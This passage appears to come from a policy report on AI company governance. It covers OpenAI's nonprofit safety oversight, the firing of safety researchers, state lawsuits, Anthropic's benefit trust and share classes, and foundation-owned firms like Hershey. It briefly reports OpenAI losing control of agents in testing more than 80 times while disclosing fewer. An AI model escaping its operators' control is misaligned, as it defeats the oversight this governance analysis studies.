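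Asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had employees for AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet OpenAI had promised the states that a committee of the nonprofit would oversee the company's safety work. The question was about research, so Taylor may not have meant to exclude oversight, but his testimony did not suggest that the Foundation planned a large oversight staff.

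The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum, and the hypothetical testing institute described earlier in this report would have benefited from a similar one.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this term, but compliance is hard to judge from outside. The company may have supplied everything the Foundation requested. If the committee has too little help, the Foundation's board may not have asked for more, which would be more awkward because the board can fix the shortage without the company's agreement.

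The committee may also be using the company's employees, which the memorandum allows. These employees would understand the systems well, but they would have to criticize their colleagues and then return to work for the same managers. The Foundation can easily afford its own experts, since ten of them at $1 million a year each would cost about 0.006% of its assets annually.

### The dismissal of three researchers

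The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on what employees and outside evaluators tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One disputed issue was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information they were accused of mishandling.

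The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job as its technical contact for the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

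Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They worried that the firings had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly or consult outside experts.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. Both may be partly right. A company needs rules for sharing confidential material, even with evaluators it invited, and especially when the material concerns security flaws. But if the rules were unclear, firing three people abruptly would lead other employees to tell evaluators as little as possible. That would weaken the committee too, because it would hear about fewer problems.

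METR continued to work with OpenAI after the dismissals. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI also published procedures for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the release of findings. The fired researchers had asked for clear procedures, among other things. The effect of these procedures will depend on whether employees believe that following them will protect their jobs.

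### One year later

OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The memorandum gives no exact date, but the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December, though it may have done so with little publicity. The memorandum also says little about what the report must contain, so OpenAI could describe its charitable grants and leave out the committee's work. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain what the committee knew about security incidents, when the committee had delayed models and how much staff support it had.

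The attorneys general reacted much more strongly to the security incident than to anything else at the one-year mark. Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early November, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California announced an investigation in September, served its own subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

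The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses both the Foundation and the company of misleading the public about safety and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

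OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had also had incidents, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious.

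California sued under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which it could have used without the 2025 agreement. That may have been easier than enforcing the agreement, because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records to show that it misled people. To show that directors broke their promise to consider only the mission, the state would have to prove what they were thinking about when they approved a test, or that they should have been asked to approve it.

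The complaint also raises doubts about the information the state gets under the memorandum. Senior executives are supposed to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and provide timely information about OpenAI's operations. Yet the state needed subpoenas, and it complains that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, and companies often resist broad subpoenas, but the regular meetings evidently did not give the attorney general enough information.

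The penalties could be small. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 violations would cost the Foundation and the company a combined $400,000. A court could reach a far larger figure if it counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The orders the state wants would probably matter more, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

### Was the deal a gain?

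Both attorneys general presented the agreement as a success. Jennings said it required "primacy for safety and security". California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose. The OpenAI Foundation has credited the two offices with strengthening its governance.

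Critics had doubts from the beginning. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that questions about the safeguards remained unanswered, and that OpenAI did not respond when the news outlet CalMatters asked how it would keep the Foundation independent. *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect almost the same people to both run a charity and seek a higher valuation for its company.

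Not For Private Gain's position is more mixed. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" over the original proposal. By September 2026 the group was calling the restructuring a major loss for the public. These judgments are consistent because the first compares the deal with OpenAI's December 2024 plan and the second with the old structure and its profit caps.

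The 2024 plan seems the fairer benchmark for what the states achieved. They kept the nonprofit in control, removed investors' interests from safety decisions and put the committee's power to halt releases into an agreement that OpenAI can't end alone. They were less successful at making the terms easy to check. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI appointed a second nonprofit-only director in time, but not whether directors ignored revenue when they made a safety decision or whether the committee has enough help.

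The states could have asked OpenAI to make more of the second kind of term public. For example, they could have required it to publish how many times the committee asked for a delay each year, how many staff work for the committee, and when the committee learned of each serious incident. This would reveal little about OpenAI's technology.

### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, data and children (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). In August, its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner.

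A stock market listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control. The company would need the Foundation's written approval to weaken the Class N rights or to create most new shares that vote on directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could control the board even after selling its whole financial stake, and wants the federal securities regulator to get involved. But the Foundation can choose to give up its Class N shares. If investors disliked those shares enough, the Foundation's directors might face pressure to do so, and nine of the eleven would also be directors of the company trying to sell its shares.

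The public could learn more from a stock market listing than from the annual mission report. Companies that sell shares to the public normally have to disclose their charters, important contracts and conflicts of interest, and they face lawsuits if they mislead investors. OpenAI might therefore have to publish the contract that gives the committee its approval right. It has not confirmed that this contract would stay in force after a listing.

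Stockholders would also find it much easier to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because the minimum combined stake needed would fall from about $17 billion, at OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation, to $2 million. They could argue that delaying a model was a business decision, so the directors should have considered the lost revenue, or that rushing a release was a safety decision, so the directors should have ignored revenue. Either lawsuit could require a judge to decide what "safety and security" means in OpenAI's charter.

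## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, while OpenAI is still preparing to do so. Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023. The trustees own no stock in the company and, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, do not sit on the company's board. Their main power is to choose most of Anthropic's directors.

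### What the trustees can do

The trust is a Delaware purpose trust that holds Anthropic's only Class T share. The share lets the trustees elect and remove the "Class T directors", who fill four of the seven board seats. It gives the trust no money and no vote on other shareholder matters.

Anthropic's share prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They advise executives on major decisions, and Anthropic must warn them before it takes certain steps. Under the company's charter, these include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

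Some accounts give the trust more power than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can block important decisions. The trust can probably do so only through the directors. If the trustees hear that Anthropic plans to license a dangerous model, they can ask the four directors they elected to vote against the plan, and replace any who refuse. The advance notice is useful because replacing directors takes time.

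The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust for Anthropic, write that the company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

The trustees' duty is less strict than the trust's name suggests. They must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors they elect have only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, with no special rule for safety decisions like OpenAI's.

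### The trustees and their successors

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors by majority vote, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They must also notify the board's nominating committee in advance, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Neither the consultation nor the notice gives the company a veto.

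Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchanges normally expect independent directors to run such committees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects a majority of its board, making Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?* The exemption is an odd side effect of a trust that was supposed to make Anthropic's governance more independent.

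Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Morley and colleagues say the short terms make trustees face frequent review by their peers. Short terms also let a majority drop a dissenter within a year without giving a reason, much as the directors of the Conrad Prebys Foundation dropped Debra Turner. Anthropic itself cannot dismiss a trustee, whereas Meta can order some of the Oversight Board's trustees to resign.

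Four trustees were serving when Anthropic went public, and the fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The other two had served less than five months. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

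Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first five trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' expertise may be enough for choosing directors, since a former central banker can judge whether a candidate is independent and competent, but it is less adequate if they have to decide whether management's safety assessment of a new model is wrong.

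The trustees' lack of stock is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that he sought the job while he was a trustee, and Anthropic had good reasons to want him. But a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a financial interest in pleasing it. A ban on owning shares doesn't address that interest, but a rule that former trustees must wait two years before joining Anthropic would.

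### Seats due and seats filled

According to Longterm Wiki, the trust gained the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024, the last step in the charter's original schedule. In February 2026, a new version of the charter gave the trust four seats out of seven.

| Date | What happened | Seats the trust could fill | Seats it had filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic creates the trust | 1 | 0 |
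| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins the board | At least 1 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains the right to elect a majority | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 3 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 4 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 | 3 |

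(Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust.)

This worked as a transfer covenant. The triggers were dates and sums of money, and the trust got its rights without a dispute. But nothing seems to have required the trustees to use those rights promptly. After gaining the right to appoint a majority of the board, they took about seventeen months to do so, and that majority lasted less than six weeks, from April 14 to May 22, 2026.

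Kreps's seat was still vacant in early October, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. While the seat was vacant, this rule let Dario Amodei decide votes that split evenly between the two groups.

The trustees have not explained the vacancies, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were being careful or were in no hurry. There are good reasons to be careful, since strong candidates for the board of an AI company often have conflicts of interest, and appointing a bad director is worse than leaving a seat empty.

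### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, set out five classes of common stock. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, kept all five.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
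| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The single Class F share is the main change. It gives the founders control over general matters, so they now pick the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the prospectus, as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

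The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the stock. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and the Class F share lets them keep control after they do. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

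A respectable argument for this arrangement is that founders who give away their wealth would normally lose their votes with it, and investors who care only about profit might then take over. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But the founders also run the company, so the new share gives more power to the people the trust was partly meant to check.

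The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. The trust's Class T share has no end date, so the trust's influence should grow as the founders retire.

The trust may not fully control the four of seven board seats that make up its majority. Zinner's chart of the final prospectus shows an "additional approval requirement" for one of the four but doesn't identify who gives the approval. If it must come from the founders or the rest of the board, the trustees can be sure of filling only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

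### Who can overrule the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, a failsafe that has existed from the start.

The size of that supermajority grew over time. From November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the charter, it required either the holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock or 85% of all voting power, the figure people usually quote. But loops read the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026 and found no rule letting other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which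 was then secret.

With the listing, Anthropic gave its employees some say in its governance. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that staff would get a special class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some issues. Popular AI, after reading the prospectus, says Class E stock carries votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

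Suppose the trustees elect four directors who vote to hold back a new model for six months, and the founders want to end the trust's power over the board. On Mowshowitz's reading, two groups would have to agree to end it.

1. At least four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share.
2. The employees must support the change with their Class E shares.

If the employees refuse, the trustees keep their power, even though the founders can win any ordinary shareholder vote. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, but their Class N shares do not vote on such matters. Public investors would normally have little influence either, but they would matter if most of the founders could not agree, because the Class F share would then generally follow the split among Class A votes.

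The old 85% route would have worked very differently with today's general votes. To end the trust, the founders would have needed another 34.9 percentage points on top of their 50.1%, or about 70% of the Class A holders' votes. Investors could therefore have stopped the founders from ending the trust, but could not have ended it without them.

It is hard to say how much protection the employees provide. Some joined Anthropic because of its mission and might side with trustees who wanted to delay a dangerous model. But OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, and a long delay could lower the value of Anthropic employees' stock. Rijo reports that anyone who leaves for a competitor loses their Class E shares, so staff who resign over safety and join another AI company can no longer vote to defend the trust.

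### What is public, and who can sue

For three years, outsiders discussed the trust without seeing its rules. In early October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and on October 22 Bilanz described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, to comply with securities law, Anthropic filed agreements covering the trust and the founders as exhibits to its prospectus. Its public benefit mission had not led it to publish them earlier.

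Rijo's rundown of the 33 exhibits does not list two agreements. The first is a "Voting Agreement" that loops found mentioned in the charter and worried might bind the trustees to elect particular directors. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, so it may no longer matter, but Anthropic could settle the question by releasing it. The second agreement covers the trustees' access to information, and it could be part of the trust documents. It matters more than the first because trustees need information to judge the directors they elect.

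Publication does not help outsiders enforce the rules. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic itself can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both have a reason to sue if the trustees put safety too far ahead of profit, but little reason to sue if the trustees are too timid about safety. The mission's intended beneficiaries, whom Anthropic defines as humanity in general, have no standing to sue. State attorneys general might also be unable to step in, because the trust is noncharitable.

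The trustees can sue if Anthropic ignores the rights of the Class T share. Stockholders can also sue the directors over their balancing duty. The listing cut the combined stake they need to do so from $30 billion (at a valuation of $1.5 trillion) to $2 million. A few investors who care about AI safety could probably afford that, but so could investors who want Anthropic to move faster.

### The trust's record

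The trustees' clearest achievement is electing Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan to the board. All four had led large organizations or worked at the top of one. In October 2026, Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the board's lead independent director. The four have the standing to disagree with the founders, but none is known as an expert on AI safety. They therefore depend on Anthropic's staff for technical judgments, much as OpenAI's safety committee depends on OpenAI's staff.

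The trustees also see reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic releases it. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking software, to selected organizations. The trust reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release, which suggests that the company consults it on important decisions. But Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to be careful with such a model, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if the trustees wanted a delay and the founders did not.

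A harder case came two months earlier, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The promise dated from its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, that document "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models in such a case. A longtime Anthropic critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz writes that the prospectus for the later listing presented slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together.

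Anthropic consults the trust on changes to this policy, and the board approves them, so the trustees presumably heard about the change in advance. It isn't clear what they advised. They may have accepted the serious argument that a company pausing alone would only let less careful competitors take the lead, or they may have objected privately and lost. At the time they had elected no more than half of the directors in office, so they could not count on a majority of the board to block the change. Either way, the trust did not preserve what many people regarded as Anthropic's most important safety commitment.

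The trust has a public platform. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the trustees, and the company plans to publish the report every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. If the trustees used those pages to describe a disagreement with the company, investors and journalists would read them.

### Is the failsafe prudent or disabling?

Anthropic's lawyers defend the failsafe as a sensible precaution in what they call a "modest experiment". Nobody had tried this arrangement before, and trustees who choose their own successors could go wrong in unpredictable ways. Without a failsafe, five people with no financial stake might damage a huge company and be impossible to remove. The rising threshold was meant to make the trust harder to overrule as people gained experience with it and AI became more powerful.

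Fried and Reiter, the critics of the Ben & Jerry's directors, similarly explain the failsafe as protection for investors against guardians who go wrong. Fried told Fortune that Ben & Jerry's had been "an ill-considered arrangement" and that he had assumed no one would repeat it. On this view, investors would not accept guardians without a failsafe. Staff and Microsoft overruled OpenAI's board in 2023 without any such rule, and a formal vote would at least have been more orderly.

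Critics reply that the trustees matter only when they want something the company's owners oppose. If the owners can then remove the trustees' power, the trust can act only where it was hardly needed. Even without a vote, trustees who expect to lose one may choose agreeable directors and keep their objections mild. Fried and Reiter accept that the failsafe weakens the guardians.

The strength of this objection depends on who can use the failsafe. A threshold of 85% is very hard to reach across many investors with different interests, especially for a decision that would attract press coverage, so trustees could have resisted considerable pressure under such a rule. Seven founders who have worked together for years, and the staff they hired, could agree much faster.

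The original justification for the failsafe also fits the new arrangement less well. Morley and colleagues wrote that the failsafe "safeguards the interests of stockholders", but if Mowshowitz is right, the people who bought stock in November cannot use it. Only the managers and employees whom the trustees oversee can. The change may still protect the mission from outside investors, who might have wanted to abolish the trust to raise profits, but it does little to protect it from the founders if they come to believe that Anthropic must move faster to keep up.

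Anthropic could keep a failsafe but make it less of a threat to the trustees. It could require six months between a proposal to strip the trust of its powers and the vote, so that nobody could push the change through in the middle of a dispute over one model. It could also guarantee the trustees the right to publish their reasons before the vote. Founders with a good case for the change would lose little from either rule.

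The trust has not yet faced a real test. No one appears to have used the failsafe, and the trustees have not publicly opposed the company on anything. This could equally mean that the trust works quietly through well-chosen directors or that it is powerless.

### After the listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and the public offering raised about $81 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale. The trust kept all its seats after the offering. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who actually gets to say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The trust's four directors formally have that power.

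But besides votes, they would have to consider Anthropic's finances. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and some also lend it money. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all on computing. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips, at 9% interest, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. If the board held back a major model, Anthropic could therefore lose revenue and cheap financing at the same time.

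Microsoft had this kind of leverage over OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic is somewhat safer because it has several suppliers. Zinner points out that these contracts aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

Anthropic also has enough cash that, for at least the next year, its directors could delay a model by several months and the company could still pay its suppliers. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had.

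## Foundation-owned companies and studies comparing governance forms

Anthropic's trust is three years old, but some charities and foundations have controlled large companies for about a century. A trust that supports a children's school has held a controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey since 1918. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, established in Denmark in 1924, controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Researchers use the term "industrial foundation" for a nonprofit whose main goal is to preserve a company. These foundations are most common in Northern Europe, and Denmark has enough of them for statistical studies.

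### Who votes and who gets the money

A foundation can control a company without owning most of it if its shares carry extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports holding more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares and more than 70% of the votes. It appoints most of the company's directors, and employees elect the others. The foundation's articles require it to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

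The Hershey trust has about 80% of the votes and appoints all the company's directors. Its trustees choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter, the critics of the Ben & Jerry's directors, write that the trustees' only duty is to keep money flowing to the school the trust funds, and that they would breach that duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit.

The German engineering company Bosch separates voting rights from profits. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity but has no control rights, and spends its dividends on the founder's public welfare priorities. A separate industrial trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the rest. The people who control Bosch therefore gain little when it pays a larger dividend. Anthropic's trust also votes without receiving profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has both control and a huge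 financial stake. But Bosch has no outside investors who might object to its trustees' decisions.

### What the Danish studies found

Several studies have found that foundation-owned companies are, on average, about as profitable as others or slightly more so, even though economic theory predicts trouble for them. Their foundations usually choose their own board members and have no owners waiting for dividends, so nobody outside can easily punish wasteful managers. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, and also concludes that this form of ownership is financially sustainable. It warns that success depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". One possible explanation for the companies' profitability, given in *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023),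 is that foundations care more about a company's survival than about short-term gains.

Much of the Danish evidence comes from a project led by the economist Steen Thomsen at Copenhagen Business School. Starting in late 2011, twelve researchers worked with Denmark's statistics office and business authority to map all the country's industrial foundations and the companies they owned, according to the school's *Industrial foundations live forever*. Because they covered every foundation, their evidence is not limited to famous successes such as Novo Nordisk.

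Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also replaced managers less often, had less debt, survived longer and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

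Thomsen said the biggest surprise was that industrial foundations "live five times longer than other types of companies". Part of the difference may be legal. Thomsen and colleagues explain that a foundation cannot be dissolved while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt. Founders also tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, while many ordinary companies fail while young and small. A fair test would compare companies of similar size, age and industry.

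The finding about managers is ambiguous too. A company that rarely replaces its managers may have chosen them well and given them time to carry out long projects, or its board may be too comfortable to fire anyone. Profits that match those of other companies suggest that such boards are not widespread, but a particular company may still have one.

Foundations that own companies fund some of this research. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg, supports an international project described in the foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. The project will match foundation-owned companies with comparable family businesses and investor-owned companies, which should make its results more informative than a simple comparison of averages.

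### Survival is not the same as keeping a mission

Suppose a foundation had owned a cigarette company since 1920 and spent the dividends on hospitals. The company might have had one owner, loyal managers, little debt and a hundred years of steady profit. It would look excellent in the Danish statistics because they do not include the deaths of smokers.

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Thomsen and colleagues note that a foundation's charter typically makes owning the company its most important objective, so the foundation achieves much of what its founder wanted if the company survives. A safety body, by contrast, may have to ask a company to delay its best product or give up a market.

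Legal scholars disagree about how much these companies owe to their missions. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) argue that a shared purpose can partly replace shareholder control, which helps explain why nonprofit businesses thrive in fields from AI to brewing. Eldar and Ørberg (2026) reply in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that some nonprofits control businesses to earn income for a charity, as the Hershey trust does, while others do so to make the business itself follow a mission, as the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to do.

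This distinction weakens any argument that applies Denmark's experience to AI. Novo Nordisk can serve its foundation's charitable aims by selling as much medicine as possible and paying dividends. Its long success is good evidence that a foundation can own a profitable company, but little evidence of whether a foundation can make a company give up profit.

Eldar and Ørberg also argue that reforms should protect mission-driven businesses from their investors more than from donors or founders. Their argument fits OpenAI's history, in which investors pressed to end the nonprofit's control, but it fits Anthropic less well because its founders can outvote its investors.

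One study comes closer to measuring a company's social conduct. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, across 28 countries, foundation-owned companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores were 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than those of conventional companies. This supports foundation ownership, although founders who care about environmental and social issues may be more likely to create foundations. ESG scores also combine many subjects, so a company could improve its score by cutting emissions while ignoring the promise its foundation was created to protect.

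### Hershey's canceled sale

In 2002 the Hershey trustees asked the company to find a buyer. Hershey shares made up more than 58% of the trust's assets, and the trustees reasonably wanted to spread the risk. But the town of Hershey, which Milton Hershey had built around his factory, also depended on the company, and residents marched against the sale.

On August 12, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a county court to require its approval for any sale. Eleven days later, he asked for an order barring the trustees from committing to a sale in the meantime. Judge Warren Morgan issued the order on September 4, when final bids were only a few weeks away.

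Morgan considered how the sale would affect both the town and the charity. A former Hershey chief executive testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and consider closing plants. Morgan also doubted that the school needed the sale. In 1999 the trust's own officers had told the court that it had more than enough money to run the school forever, and the trust had accumulated $750 million in income. A 1999 state law required trustees to diversify, but it did not apply to older trusts. The trustees had not explained why they couldn't sell some shares and still keep control.

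An appeals court upheld the order on September 18. Colins (2002), in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, considered only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds". The majority left open whether an attorney general can block an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public. Judge Pellegrini dissented, pointing out that the trust deed gave the trustees sole authority over investments. He said Fisher was acting like a co-trustee and warned that an attorney general with such power could interfere in the decisions of every charity in the state.

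The trustees called off the sale. Wrigley had offered about $12 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes had jointly offered about $10.2 billion, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet* reported that Robert Vowler, president of the company that managed the trust, said the decision was financial but also that the trustees had to be "very mindful" of the injunction. They might have rejected both bids anyway, but the injunction probably changed the result, since it prevented them from accepting Wrigley's offer while it was available.

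In October, Morgan dismissed the injunction because there was no longer a sale to stop. At Fisher's request, he ordered the trust to notify the attorney general promptly if it ever planned to sell control again.

The case was unusually easy to enforce for several reasons. A sale happens on a particular day and is very hard to undo, so a judge could see why it should wait. Fisher did not have to prove that the trustees had neglected their mission over many years. He also had strong support from people who feared for their jobs and could vote in the next election for attorney general. If an AI company quietly shortened its safety tests, an attorney general might not hear about it and would not have a town protesting in support of enforcement.

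Fisher's success may also have cost the school money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2008) calculated that Hershey's investors had earned almost nothing in five years, even with dividends, while Nestlé's had earned 19% a year. This doesn't show how much the trust lost, because that depends on the terms of a sale and what the trustees would have bought with the proceeds. But the trust did not solve its original problem, as Fortune (2016) reported that it had more than two-thirds of its investments in Hershey by 2016.

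That year the food company Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey, and Hershey's board unanimously rejected it. The trust was in a poor position to judge such an offer. It had fired one executive who pleaded guilty to wire fraud and another whose leaked letter described bitter feuds inside the trust. Fortune reported that the attorney general, who would have a say in any sale, was also caught up in a controversy. Outside enforcement had worked in 2002, but it had not made the trust well run, and the official responsible for enforcement could also be caught up in controversy.

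### Novo Nordisk's new board

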